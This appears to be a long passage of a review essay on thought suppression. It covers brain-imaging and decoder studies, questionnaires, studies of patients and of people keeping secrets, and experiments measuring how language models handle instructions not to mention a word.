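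Changing one feature at a time would show which of them matters. Experimenters could ask people to avoid thinking of whatever goes with "ordeal" for five minutes without a break, or to suppress a named white bear for four seconds at a time. If naming the thought makes suppression fail, the first group should do well and the second badly. The dieter could try something similar by replacing the rule "don't think about cake" with a rule to stop whatever the bakery window brings to mind.

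## Brain recordings made while people suppress a thought

A dieter who says he passed the bakery without thinking of cake may have missed the thought or kept quiet about it. To rely less on such reports, researchers have recorded brain activity while people suppress a thought. Most use *functional magnetic resonance imaging* (fMRI), which tracks the oxygen that blood carries to active parts of the brain. It locates activity to within a few millimetres but lags several seconds behind it. Electrodes on the scalp detect changes within milliseconds but locate them only roughly.

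### Steady effort and sudden alarms

Mitchell, Heatherton and colleagues (2007), in *Separating Sustained From Transient Aspects of Cognitive Control During Thought Suppression*, scanned 17 people with fMRI in alternating two-minute periods. While a red traffic light was showing, participants tried not to think of a white bear. While a green one was showing, they could think about anything, including white bears. In both periods they pressed a button whenever a white bear came to mind, so the researchers could compare brain activity during the same thought and finger movement when the thought was forbidden and when it was allowed.

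The right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area towards the front of the brain that helps people stick to a demanding rule, was more active throughout the red periods than the green ones, but it responded about equally to forbidden and permitted bears. The anterior cingulate cortex, which lies between the two halves of the brain, responded more strongly to a forbidden bear than to a permitted one, though it was no more active in red periods overall.

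The recordings fit two readings of Wegner's theory. In one, the steady activity is the operating process and the brief activity is the monitoring process. Mitchell and colleagues, who included Wegner, describe the theory differently. In their version, the lasting process keeps the forbidden thought represented in the mind, which is the monitoring process's job, and the brief one restores control after a lapse, which sounds like the operating process starting up again. Wegner's monitoring process is also supposed to run the whole time and catch thoughts before they reach awareness, but the cingulate response accompanied thoughts that people had already noticed, so it looks more like a reaction to those thoughts than a search for them. Almost any theory in which people follow a rule and notice when they break it would predict something similar.

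Suppression didn't help these people much. Over 12 minutes of each task, they reported an average of 42.6 thoughts of a bear when the thought was forbidden and 39.4 when it was permitted, a difference well within chance. Suppressors usually do better than this, though the result doesn't amount to immediate enhancement. The alternating design doesn't explain the poor result, because many green (permitted) periods came just after a red (forbidden) one. Rebound, if it is real, would have raised the count of permitted thoughts and made suppression look more effective than it was.

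The statistics were lenient too. If researchers test 20,000 points in the brain and accept any result that chance would produce one time in a thousand, about 20 points will pass by luck. Mitchell and colleagues required at least five neighbouring points to pass together, which removes many false alarms, but they acknowledge that their overall standard was looser than the usual one in twenty. This is easier to defend because they had predicted both regions in advance. However, forbidden bears also produced stronger responses in many other places, most of all in visual areas at the back of the brain, so the effect was not specific to the cingulate.

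They also acknowledge that people may not have reported every thought of a bear, and argue that missed reports could only hide a difference between the two kinds of thought. That is true if the missed thoughts resemble the reported ones. But if people told not to think of a bear ignored faint thoughts of one and pressed the button only for vivid ones, the extra vividness alone could create a difference.

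### A forbidden word on the screen

Electrodes are better suited to testing whether a suppressed word stays active. About 400 milliseconds after someone reads a word, the voltage at the scalp dips. This dip, called the *N400*, is usually smaller when the word's meaning was already active. In *Why the white bear is still there*, Giuliano and Wicha (2010) recorded the N400 while people decided whether strings of letters were words and either suppressed or expressed thoughts of a particular word.

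The N400 indicated that the word's meaning was more active during suppression than during expression. The N1, an earlier part of the electrical response, suggested that people expressing the thought gave the word more perceptual processing. Closer visual attention alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the suppressors' stronger reaction. Giuliano and Wicha also found some evidence of rebound after suppression ended.

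This is good evidence that the brain keeps a trace of the target. But it has the same weakness as the colour-naming experiments, because the forbidden word appears on the screen. An N400 is too small to measure reliably from one presentation, so researchers average over many and can't use it to find the moment when someone had a forbidden thought.

### Apples and broccoli

Koenig-Robert and Pearson (2020), in *Decoding Nonconscious Thought Representations during Successful Thought Suppression*, looked for the thought without showing people a picture of it. According to UNSW's account of the study, *Can't get you outta my head* (2020), 15 people read a prompt for a red apple or green broccoli. On some trials they visualised the object. On others they tried for 12 seconds not to visualise it, without replacing it with another thought, and then reported whether they had succeeded.

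The researchers used a *decoder*, a computer program that works much like the probes other researchers use on language models. They trained it to distinguish apples from broccoli using brain activity from the visualising trials, then applied it to the suppression trials. Even when people reported success, the program could identify the suppressed object from activity in visual areas. Guessing between two objects is right 50 percent of the time, and "decodable" means only that the program was reliably better than that, not that it was nearly always right.

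Koenig-Robert and Pearson partly answer whether people simply failed to admit that the thought had come to mind. Reported successes came with more activity in brain areas involved in control, and reported failures with more activity in areas involved in vision and memory, so the reports reflected a real difference. But the same pattern would appear if people reported strong images and left out weak ones. UNSW adds that eight of the 15 participants were confident that they had succeeded, so the most striking claim may depend on very few people.

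The slowness of the blood signal is another problem. When Mitchell and colleagues analysed the response to a single thought, they allowed 20 seconds for the signal to return to normal. Someone who pictured broccoli for one second after reading the prompt, then got rid of it, might still have a broccoli-like signal for much of a 12-second trial. And since everyone either visualised the object or suppressed it, the experiment can't separate the effect of the ban from that of reading the word. The result is evidence of persistence at most, in the sense used for the dieter at the bus stop.

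An earlier behavioural study from the same laboratory makes the leftover-word explanation less likely. When one eye sees a red pattern and the other a green one, people tend to see one colour at a time, and imagining red beforehand makes them more likely to see red. In *Measuring Thought-Control Failure*, Kwok, Leys and colleagues ran five experiments with 67 people and found a similar bias towards the colour of an object people had tried not to think about, even when they reported no intrusive thoughts. The bias disappeared when people thought of something else instead. Those people also knew what the target was, so knowing it wasn't enough to cause the bias, although the substitute thought may have erased any trace of the target.

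People often reported that they had succeeded in suppressing the thought, so Pearson went too far when he told UNSW that the scans help explain why trying not to think about something "always fails". If a dieter's visual cortex holds a faint trace of cake but he doesn't experience a thought of cake, he has got what he wanted, at least for now.

### Less activity in the hippocampus

Recordings from the think/no-think task look quite different. According to Niczyporuk, activity usually rises in the right prefrontal cortex and falls in the *hippocampus*, a structure deep in the brain that people need to retrieve memories. Activity in these two regions also predicts how people do on the later memory test.

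Here too, the choice of comparison matters. If researchers compare suppression only with recall, hippocampal activity may look reduced during suppression just because recall raises it. Depue, Curran and Banich (2007) raised this problem with earlier work and tested for an actual decrease. In their 16 participants, who suppressed emotional memories, activity fell below the baseline. *Hippocampal GABA enables inhibitory control over unwanted thoughts*, a brain-scanning study of 24 adults, lists similar decreases for words, objects, scenes, personal memories and fears about the future.

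The increase in prefrontal activity is less consistent than the decrease elsewhere. In *Neural Correlates of Direct and Indirect Suppression of Autobiographical Memories*, people had less visual and hippocampal activity when they avoided a personal memory than when they recalled it, but the only increase was in a small patch of the right parietal cortex, outside the prefrontal cortex. Even when both changes appear together, fMRI alone can't establish that the prefrontal cortex is reducing activity in the other region.

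*Suppression weakens unwanted memories via a sustained reduction of neural reactivation* (Meyer and Benoit, 2022) also used a decoder, which makes it a better comparison with the broccoli experiment. Its 33 participants suppressed memories of unpleasant scenes. When they later tried to recall the scenes, their brains reactivated the associated patterns less than before. The paper's reviewers pointed out that nobody had asked participants during the task whether the scenes were intruding, so it is hard to know how well participants had kept the scenes out of mind.

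A brain region can be less active and still contain a decodable pattern, so reduced activity in one experiment doesn't contradict successful decoding in another. The experiments also measured different stages, as Koenig-Robert and Pearson decoded what remained of a thought during suppression, while Meyer and Benoit measured reactivation afterwards. The cues differed too, since people can hardly read "broccoli" without thinking of broccoli, but a person who sees a reminder may be able to stop the memory before it comes to mind.

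In *Maintenance suppression and retrieval suppression share common neural mechanisms*, Jerinic-Brodeur, Bretton and colleagues (2026) scanned 51 people who either pushed out a picture they were holding in mind or stopped a reminder from bringing one back. The two tasks produced distinguishable brain patterns, but when a picture intruded despite the attempt to stop it, the pattern became more like that of pushing a picture out. People therefore seem to use one method to keep a memory from coming to mind and another to remove it if it does. Following the white bear instruction probably requires more of the second, because the instruction itself puts the thought in people's heads. The brain patterns show which kind of control someone is using but don't identify the picture they are thinking of.

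### A trace that nobody experiences

A decoder can use any consistent difference between the brain activity that goes with apples and the activity that goes with broccoli. That difference might come from experiencing an image, but it might also come from reading a word or preparing for a task. In an earlier experiment, Koenig-Robert and Pearson (2019), in *Decoding the contents and strength of imagery before volitional engagement*, could tell which of two images people would choose to imagine as much as 11 seconds before they chose. It seems unlikely that people were experiencing the image all that time.

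People with *aphantasia*, who report little or no visual imagery, provide a harder test. In *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked about 15 of them, and a similar number of people with ordinary imagery, to look at striped patterns and to try to imagine them. The researchers could decode which pattern people were trying to imagine from activity in the primary visual cortex, equally well in both groups. A decoder trained on activity from seeing the patterns also worked on imagining in people with ordinary imagery, but not in people with aphantasia, so their visual cortex activity when they tried to imagine a pattern was unlike their activity when they saw it.

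Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what to call this. Michel, Morales and colleagues, in *Aphantasia as imagery blindsight*, think aphantasia is best explained as having mental images without being conscious of them. Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025), in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*, reply that activity that doesn't resemble perception shouldn't count as imagery. Blomkvist (2025), in *Unconscious imagery in aphantasia*, agrees that the result is a problem for the idea of unconscious images, because an image without the content or format of seeing couldn't do what people expect images to do. But she thinks one study can't settle the question.

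There is somewhat more reason to call the trace of suppressed broccoli an image by Scholz and colleagues' standard, since a decoder trained on deliberate imagery could read it. It is less clear whether a decoder trained on seeing could too. According to the abstract of the preprint, *Decoding non-conscious thought representations during successful thought suppression*, it could, but the published abstract mentions only imagery.

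*Working memory signals in early visual cortex* (2024) found that researchers could reconstruct remembered images from brain activity equally well in people with strong and weak imagery. Better reconstructions went with more accurate memories, including in people who reported no imagery. The researchers suggest that this activity may help people remember, even if they don't experience a picture.

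None of this proves that a particular trace is unconscious. Mckilliam and Kirberg (2025), in *Aphantasia and the unconscious imagery hypothesis*, warn that people may have images and not report them. Phillips (2025), in *Aphantasia reimagined*, suggests that people with aphantasia still have a sense of where things are in an imagined space, which vividness questionnaires don't measure. People suppressing a thought may also have it without noticing. In *Unnoticed intrusions*, people tried to suppress thoughts of a former partner and reported any they noticed. When the experimenters interrupted them to ask, they were sometimes already thinking of that person, and this happened more often under cognitive load.

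If a decoder detects a pattern associated with cake in the brain activity of a dieter who reports not thinking about it, there are at least four possible explanations.

| What happened | Is his report honest? | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The activity never became an experience | Yes | Ruling out the other three |
| He thought of cake without noticing | Yes | Interrupting him at random moments to ask |
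| He had a faint thought and decided it didn't count | More or less | Asking him to rate how strong any thought was |
| He noticed the thought and hid it | No | Giving him a reason to admit it |

A scan can also miss a forbidden thought. *Uncovering the Role of the Early Visual Cortex in Visual Mental Imagery* (2024) argues that this area is active mostly when people imagine fine detail. A dieter who thinks "I'd love some cake" in words, or pictures only a vague brown lump, might show no activity there, so a lack of activity doesn't mean that he suppressed the thought.

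### From fifteen people to one

A decoder can perform better than chance across a group, beyond reasonable doubt, and still be very little help in working out what one person was suppressing at a given moment. Suppose it distinguishes apples from broccoli correctly 60 percent of the time, and 15 people each do 40 trials. It gets 360 of the 600 trials right, and guessing would get at least that many right less than once in a million experiments. For one person, it gets 24 of 40 right, and guessing would do at least that well about 13 percent of the time. On a single trial, it is wrong two times in five.

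An average can also describe nobody in the group. If the decoder were right 70 percent of the time for five people and no better than guessing for the other ten, it would average about 57 percent, and a reader might wrongly conclude that everyone keeps a faint trace of the thought. People do differ in what they report. In Mitchell and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation of reported bear thoughts during suppression was 32.2, three-quarters of the average.

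More data from the same person helps a decoder recognize that person's thoughts. PsyPost's *Neuroimaging study sheds light on how to clear thoughts* describes an fMRI study in which 60 people held pictures in mind and then replaced them, suppressed them or cleared their minds. The researchers first had to learn what each person's brain activity looked like while that person thought of each kind of picture. A decoder for the dieter's thoughts of cake would probably also need to be trained on scans of him deliberately thinking about cake.

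## Surveys, patients and people who keep secrets

If suppression makes thoughts worse, the effect should be most noticeable in people with more at stake than a volunteer who briefly tries not to think of a white bear in a laboratory. A father who keeps imagining that he will hurt his baby may fight the thought for years, and a woman hiding an affair could lose her marriage if she reveals it. But researchers can't assign people obsessions or affairs, so most of the evidence compares people who already differed in other ways.

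### What the white bear questionnaire measures

In 1994, Wegner and Zanakos published the *White Bear Suppression Inventory*, a questionnaire meant to identify people who habitually suppress their thoughts. It has 15 statements, such as "I always try to put problems out of mind". *Do Trait Emotional Intelligence and Dispositional Mindfulness Have a Complementary Effect* describes a version in which people rate each statement from 1 to 5, so totals range from 15 to 75.

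According to the Association for Contextual Behavioral Science's *White Bear Suppression Inventory (WBSI)*, people with high scores also tend to score higher on standard measures of depression, anxiety and obsessions. Niczyporuk lists studies that found similar links with post-traumatic stress, eating disorders, gambling, drug craving and severe pain. These correlations alone don't show that suppressing thoughts makes people ill.

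Only some of the statements are about suppression, while others are about whether unwanted thoughts keep coming. Suppose six are about trying to suppress thoughts and six are about having intrusions. A man who suppresses thoughts often and successfully might give 5 to each suppression statement and 1 to each intrusion statement. A man who has constant intrusions but rarely fights them might do the opposite. Both would score 36, though the second man hardly suppresses anything. *The White Bear Suppression Inventory (WBSI) Focuses on Failing Suppression Attempts* (2003) makes this criticism in its title.

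When researchers score the two kinds of statement separately, illness is linked mostly to the intrusions. *Fifteen Years Controlling Unwanted Thoughts*, a review of a related questionnaire, reports that the intrusion items correlated moderately with anxiety and depression, while the suppression items didn't. Niczyporuk describes a study in which smokers who had tried and failed to quit reported more intrusive thoughts about smoking than those who had succeeded, but no more suppression. In a sample of adolescents, those who reported more suppression had *less* generalised anxiety. But Rassin found that the suppression items predicted depressive symptoms in people without a diagnosis and general psychological problems in patients.

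Some researchers doubt that the inventory should be split. Palm and Strong analysed it as a measure of one main trait and found that six of the 15 items provided most of the information about that trait. But the inventory would also appear to measure a single trait if people with more intrusions simply had more to suppress. Their answers to both kinds of statement would rise together, whether the intrusions or the suppression came first.

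Niczyporuk recommends that researchers adjust for how many intrusions people have before they attribute any harm to suppression. This is sensible if intrusions lead people to suppress. But if Wegner is right, suppression does its harm by causing intrusions, and holding intrusions constant would remove the effect being studied. The unadjusted correlations are more informative here, because if suppression makes people ill by causing intrusions, it should still correlate with illness. The review of the related questionnaire found no such correlation.

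A newer questionnaire, the *Thought Suppression Inventory*, has separate scales for intrusions, attempts at suppression and successful suppression. Niczyporuk reports that, on the revised version, people who said they suppressed thoughts successfully had fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress and obsessive-compulsive disorder. People who reported more attempts had more symptoms, but they also had more intrusions, and the researchers didn't separate the two. So symptoms seem to be linked more to failing at suppression than to attempting it.

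The newer questionnaire has problems too. The scale for attempts is statistically the weakest of the three, and "successful" means only that people think they succeed, which is easy to think if they have few unwanted thoughts. Some intrusion items are also close to being symptoms. *Understanding Dysregulated Behaviors and Compulsions* quotes items from the original version such as "I am unable to concentrate", which many depressed people would agree with whether or not they had intrusive thoughts. Most researchers have kept using the old inventory. By Niczyporuk's count, other publications had cited the paper on the revised version 21 times by mid-2025, while the 1994 paper was cited about 900 times over the same period.

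### Suppressing a thought for days

Questionnaires can't show whether suppression or intrusions came first, but an experiment can, if it lasts long enough and uses thoughts that matter to the participants. The four-day study by Trinder and Salkovskis comes closest. Each participant picked one of their own negative intrusive thoughts and recorded it every time it occurred. The experimenters randomly assigned participants to suppress the thought when it occurred, think about it, or only record it. The suppression group recorded more thoughts than either of the other groups and found them more uncomfortable.

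This study is better than most white bear experiments because it included a group that only kept a record, which shows roughly what happens when people leave a thought alone. All three groups also had to write things down. Salkovskis and Campbell, in *Thought suppression induces intrusion in naturally occurring negative intrusive thoughts*, likewise found that suppressing one's own intrusive thoughts can increase them.

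However, counting occurrences may exaggerate the difference. Someone who dwells on an illness for ten minutes is counted as having one thought about it, while someone who pushes the thought away five times in that period is counted as having five, even if he spends less time on it in total. The suppressors also had a reason to treat each thought as a failure, which could have made them quicker to notice it and more upset by it. Their greater discomfort is harder to attribute to the counting method, and it may matter more than the count to a person with an intrusive thought.

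*Long term consequences of suppression of intrusive anxious thoughts and repressive coping* (2006) followed people for a week after they suppressed thoughts about events that had made them anxious. Those with a repressive coping style, who habitually turn away from distress, had the most intrusions that week. The study suggests that their style works in the short run but backfires later. But the experimenters couldn't assign people a coping style, so some other difference between them may be responsible. People who score high on the white bear inventory also tend to score low on repression. If repression means roughly the same thing in both studies, the inventory would miss many of the people whose thoughts returned most.

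### Why facing a thought helps

Patients with obsessions or traumatic memories often try hard to avoid them, with little success. In *exposure therapy*, a therapist has the patient repeatedly bring the thought to mind on purpose. Niczyporuk notes that clinical guidelines recommend this therapy as one of the first treatments for obsessive-compulsive disorder and post-traumatic stress.

It might help for several reasons. The father who fears hurting his baby can learn that having the thought doesn't lead him to act on it. His alarm also weakens with repetition, which psychologists call *habituation*. Going over a traumatic memory can help a patient place the event in the past and connect it with what he has learned since, so that the memory stops seeming like a warning of present danger.

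Patients get better when exposure ends their suppression, but that doesn't show that suppression made them ill. Physiotherapy can help a stiff knee even though a lack of physiotherapy didn't injure it. Suppression might also prolong an illness without any ironic effect. If the father pushes the thought away each time, he never learns that it is harmless, and he stays frightened even if the thought comes no more often than it would have otherwise. The success of exposure supports this explanation at least as well as it supports Wegner's.

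Comparing patients with healthy people doesn't settle it either. As Niczyporuk points out, attempts to avoid or suppress intrusions are part of the diagnostic criteria for both disorders, so suppression and illness are partly linked by definition. If patients were ill because their thoughts rebound, they should show more rebound than other people in the laboratory. Abramowitz and colleagues found that they didn't, though few of the studies included patients.

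Some treatments even ask patients to put thoughts aside. A therapist may have a worrier postpone his worries to a fixed time and place, so he has to interrupt any that come up earlier. In a therapy for depressive rumination, patients plan what to think or do instead when they notice themselves starting to brood. Both treatments seem to require some suppression, though neither is described with that word. Mamat and colleagues ask whether "letting go" of thoughts in mindfulness meditation is also a form of suppression. That depends on whether the meditator is trying to get rid of the thought or has merely stopped following it, which would be hard for an observer to tell.

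Talking about a trauma can also come too early. In the 1980s, practitioners began to offer *debriefing*, in which people discussed a traumatic event and their reactions soon after it. Debriefing resembles exposure, but studies found it ineffective or even harmful, and the World Health Organization doesn't recommend it. Newer methods have people do something visually demanding in the first hours, such as playing the computer game Tetris, so that the images are less likely to settle in memory. Some trials found over 60 percent fewer intrusions, although a recent replication across several laboratories didn't fully support the method. Niczyporuk concludes that it is better at first not to think about the event. This may be right, but the Tetris results are better evidence for distraction than for suppression, because a person absorbed in the game isn't checking for a forbidden thought.

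Being bad at suppression may also help cause the illness. Niczyporuk describes a brain-scanning study of trauma survivors by Mary and colleagues. Those without post-traumatic stress disorder could suppress memories in the think/no-think task, and activity in their control regions was linked to activity in memory regions. Those with the disorder failed at the task and showed no such link. But the scans came after the trauma, so we can't tell from them whether the disorder or the poor suppression came first.

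### From keeping a secret to thinking about it

Patients usually want to get rid of a thought because it is painful, but people with secrets also worry that someone might find out. Studying them is the closest psychologists have come to studying a mind that is being watched.

Lane and Wegner (1995) proposed that secrecy leads to preoccupation. Someone hiding an affair, for example, tries not to think about it in company because she might let something slip. Trying to suppress the thought makes it more accessible, so it intrudes. The intrusion alarms her, so she tries harder to suppress the thought, and the cycle continues. Harvard University's *Psychology of Secrecy* adds that people come to exaggerate the importance of a secret in this way, and that people who keep an affair secret become more attracted to their lovers than they might if the relationship were public. The claim about attraction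 may reverse cause and effect, since people may try hardest to hide the affairs that matter most to them.

In the laboratory, Lane and Wegner had volunteers keep something trivial secret, such as the word "mountain". According to Slepian, Halevy and Galinsky (2019), suppression was likely to fail when a second task took up people's attention. This fits ironic process theory, but it adds little to the white bear experiments under cognitive load, and the volunteers had far less at stake than people who keep secrets from a spouse.

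### Hiding an eating disorder in an interview

Smart and Wegner (1999), in *Covering Up What Can't Be Seen*, studied a secret that people already had. They recruited 29 female students who had signs of anorexia or bulimia and had told hardly anyone, and 32 who had no such signs. An interviewer began with harmless questions about college and moved on to meals, weight and fear of becoming fat.

Before the interview, the experimenters randomly assigned each woman to play someone with an eating disorder or someone without one. A woman with signs of a disorder who played someone without one was hiding it. If she played someone with a disorder, she could answer frankly and say afterwards that she had been acting. The women believed the interviewer would take their answers as true, and nobody told them to suppress anything.

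Afterwards, they rated from 1 to 7 how often they had pushed away thoughts about their eating or body. They also rated how often such thoughts had popped into mind and how often they had tried to have them. Smart and Wegner measured intrusion as

popped into mind ÷ (popped into mind + tried to think).

A second study repeated the procedure with 74 other women.

| Women and the role they played | Suppression, study 1 | Intrusion, study 1 | Suppression, study 2 | Intrusion, study 2 |
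|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of a disorder, hiding it | 5.71 | 0.63 | 5.19 | 0.60 |
| Signs of a disorder, playing someone with one | 3.53 | 0.54 | 4.33 | 0.58 |
| No signs, pretending to have a disorder | 3.44 | 0.57 | 4.09 | 0.57 |
| No signs, playing someone without one | 2.62 | 0.54 | 2.74 | 0.50 |

The fairest test compares the top two rows, because these women were randomly assigned to hide their disorder or not. In the first study, those hiding it reported clearly more suppression and somewhat more intrusion. In the second, both differences were smaller and could have been due to chance. Smart and Wegner describe the finding as replicated, which overstates the second study's results.

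The intrusion score is also hard to interpret, because deliberate thoughts lower it. If two women both give a 5 for thoughts that popped into mind, but one gives a 3 for deliberate thoughts and the other a 4, their scores are 0.63 and 0.56. That difference is most of the gap in the first study. A woman playing someone with an eating disorder has good reason to think about eating disorders deliberately, which would lower her score without making her less troubled by intrusions.

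The second study therefore included tests that didn't depend on such ratings. At four points in the interview, the women completed fragments such as "_OUND", which can become "sound" or "pound". Those playing someone with a disorder gave more eating-related words overall, presumably because the role required them to think about the subject. Among the women hiding a disorder, such words were relatively rare at first but then increased more steeply than in the other groups combined. The questions got closer to the secret as the interview went on, so this is what you would expect if a growing risk of exposure made the thought more accessible.

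After the interview, the women named the colours of words while holding a number in memory. Those who had been hiding a disorder took 831 milliseconds to name the colours of body words, such as "thighs", and 759 for neutral words when the number had seven digits. The other groups showed no reliable slowing. But a direct test for a difference between the groups wasn't significant, and diet words, such as "calories", showed no clear effect. Smart and Wegner call these results suggestive.

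None of this showed outwardly. Judges who listened to the first study's recordings rated the women hiding a disorder at 2.32 out of 7 for discomfort, against 3.90 for women who had a disorder and played the role of someone with one. A listener guessing which women were struggling with their thoughts would probably have picked the wrong ones. Smart and Wegner suggest that the women hiding a disorder had had years of practice.

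### Secrets when nobody is asking

Slepian, Chun and Mason (2017), in *The Experience of Secrecy*, argue that hiding things in conversation is only a small part of having a secret. They define secrecy as the intention to conceal something, which a person has even with nobody around to hide it from. In two online studies of 200 people each, they asked about 38 common kinds of secret. People had 13 of these on average. For each secret they had, people estimated how often in the past 30 days they had hidden it from the person they were keeping it from, and how often it had come to mind when they weren't with that person.

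| Times in the past month, per secret | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Hid it during an interaction | 1.77 | 2.44 |
| Thought of it away from that person | 4.24 | 4.82 |

The more often people thought about a secret, the more they felt it harmed their well-being. How often they had to hide it made no further difference. In the second study, people thought about current secrets about 1.6 more times a month than about things they had once kept secret. This suggests that secrecy itself contributes to these thoughts, although people may also stop hiding something because it no longer troubles them.

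The counts show that secrets come to mind even when nobody is asking about them and there is no immediate risk of giving them away. They don't show that company makes a secret easier to forget, because most people spend far more time away from any particular person than with them. Suppose a woman who is hiding an affair spends two waking hours a day with her husband and fourteen without him. At the first study's rates, she would hide the affair about once in every 34 hours with him and think of it about once in every 99 hours without him. Slepian and colleagues also didn't count thoughts that came to people while they were hiding a secret.

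Fear might not be necessary either. In *A Process Model of Having and Keeping Secrets*, Slepian (2022) proposes that intending to keep a secret makes people more sensitive to reminders of it, much as someone with a letter to post notices postboxes. This explanation doesn't require a monitoring process that primes a forbidden thought. But if intention were enough, planned surprises should come to mind as readily as other secrets, and they were the only kind that people hid more often than they thought about. People look forward to a surprise party, which suggests that worry helps bring other secrets to mind. *Secrecy in Everyday Life* (Bianchi, Greenaway and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies of daily life in which people were more likely to think about a secret when they felt worse about it.

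A person can be ashamed of a secret without fearing that anyone will discover it. Davis, Brazeau and colleagues (2021), in *Secrets, Psychological Health, and the Fear of Discovery*, define fear of discovery as the fear that a secret will come out in some way other than by choice. They propose that this fear, rather than a secretive nature, may explain why people who keep secrets from their partners are unhappier. *Self‐concealment, secrecy, and guilt* surveyed 635 adults with a secret from their partner four times at two-week intervals. The more secretive people were more preoccupied with the secret, more prone to suppress it, and felt more guilt. These findings fit a cycle driven by fear of what the partner would do, but the surveys didn't vary that fear.

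Smart and Wegner's two studies are still the best evidence that the risk of being found out makes a thought more intrusive, because they are the only ones of these studies that randomly assigned people with a real secret to hide it or not. But hiding it reliably increased intrusive thoughts only in the first study. The women hiding a secret in that study also had to play a false role, which alone might have kept the subject in mind. An experimenter could separate the effect of risk from the effect of acting by having everyone hide the same thing with the same lies and telling only half of them that a machine would detect nervousness.

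## Language models told not to think of something

Smart and Wegner had to infer what their volunteers were thinking from ratings, word fragments and colour-naming times. With a language model, researchers can record all of its internal activity. They can give it the same task with and without a ban, starting from the same state each time, so practice and boredom can't affect the result. They can also measure what happens when nobody mentions the subject, which is hard with people.

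Several groups ran experiments like this in 2025 and 2026. Some measured how likely a model was to write a forbidden word, and others looked for the forbidden concept in the model's activity while it wrote about something else.

### How likely the forbidden word becomes

A language model writes by giving every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next and then picking one. A forbidden word therefore has a probability even if the model never writes it. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) used about 5,000 prompts to measure these probabilities in nine open models, which anyone can download and inspect. One prompt asks for a text about farm animals, adds "Do not mention sheep", and continues with a sentence about cows and pigs. They then measured how likely "sheep" was to come next.

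The text after the ban served as a cognitive load. Some of it was related to the topic, like the sentence about cows, some was grammatical filler, and some repeated what the prompt had already said. Its length ranged from nothing to 1,024 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each length, the researchers calculated

Δ = log₂ *p*(this length) − average log₂ *p*(longest texts),

where *p* is the probability of the forbidden word and "longest" means the top 5 percent. The unit is the bit, and each bit is a doubling. If "sheep" has a chance of 1 in 1,000 after the longest texts and 4 in 1,000 straight after the ban, Δ is 2 bits. Mann and colleagues call any positive value ironic rebound. In the terms used for people, it could only be immediate enhancement, because the ban is still in force.

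The table gives the average Δ over the whole range of lengths, with negative values counted as zero.

| Model | Related text | Filler | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.73 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| LFM2-350M | 2.09 | 2.49 | 0.38 |
| Pythia-410M | 2.89 | 1.62 | 0.21 |
| Bloom-560M | 4.26 | 0.88 | 4.35 |
| OPT-2.7B | 3.61 | 3.50 | 1.49 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.83 | 2.58 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.33 | 3.64 | 2.35 |
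| GPT-NeoX-20B | 4.06 | 3.80 | 3.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

Mann and colleagues conclude that related text produces the strongest effect and repetition the weakest. This is true on average (2.65 bits against 1.45), but related text had the strongest effect in only five of the nine models. The effect of related text also has an ordinary explanation, since a sentence about cows and pigs makes "sheep" a likely next word whether or not anyone has banned it.

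The comparison with cognitive load in people doesn't hold up well either. Having to remember a long number makes a person worse at keeping a thought out, but reading more text mostly moves a model further away from the word "sheep". According to the paper's abstract, the rebound effect grows with longer distracting text, yet in eight of the models it had fallen to half its peak within the shortest quarter of the texts. That is only a few tokens if the researchers used every length equally often.

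The effect also has to disappear at long lengths, because the longest texts are the baseline. So a positive Δ means the forbidden word is more likely soon after the ban than long after it. The word "sheep" would probably show the same pattern after the sentence "There are sheep on the farm".

The researchers also define a score that compares prompts containing a ban with prompts that leave out the whole instruction and so never mention sheep. Suppose the chance of "sheep" is 1 in 1,000 with no mention of sheep, 4 in 1,000 after the ban and 8 in 1,000 after a passing mention. The ban has then backfired by 2 bits compared with no mention, but helped by 1 bit compared with the passing mention. None of the study's prompts mentions the word without banning it, so priming by the instruction could explain the whole rise.

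GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, was the exception. It showed almost no rise, and after repetition the forbidden word became less likely than at baseline. Mann and colleagues suggest that its design, or its training on more artificial text, might explain this. The model may just have reacted oddly to the test's artificial prompts rather than being better at obeying bans, since it was also one of the two worst at distinguishing neutral from negative sentences about the same thing.

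To find where the effect comes from, the researchers switched off the *attention heads* in Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier words to the word the model is working on. Of the model's over 1,000 heads, 15 to 20 accounted for at least 80 percent of the effect. The heads that most reduced the chance of the forbidden word were mainly in layers 8 to 13 of 32, and those that most increased it were in layers 12 to 17. The largest single effects were about 4 units on the model's internal scale, enough to multiply the chance of a rare word by about 55.

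This looks a little like Wegner's theory, with some components pushing the word away and others bringing it back. But heads that copy recent words would also bring back "sheep". An experimenter could check by switching off the same heads after a passing remark about sheep. If this made the word less likely by the same amount, their effect would not be specific to bans.

### Finding the banned concept inside the model

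The chance that a model will write "sheep" doesn't measure whether it represents sheep while writing about something else. Ramnauth and Scassellati looked for such representations with probes, formulas that turn a model's activity into a score between 0 and 1 for a concept. They used 17 concepts, including white bears, knives and passwords, and 136 tasks, such as describing an arctic environment. Each task had five versions. One added nothing, one told the model to include the concept, and one banned mentioning it. The fourth banned the concept by describing it without naming it, and the fifth banned something unrelated, such as flowers.

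These are the average scores for Llama-3.1-8B at some of its layers.

| Layer | Never mentioned | Banned | Told to include |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 12 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 32 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

From layer 8 onwards, the banned concept scored slightly lower than a concept the model had to include, and far higher than one nobody mentioned.

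However, these scores come from the places in the prompt where the concept's name appears. A model has to process the words "white bear" when it reads them, so we would expect its activity there to reveal the concept. The scores provide little evidence about what the model represents after it has read those words.

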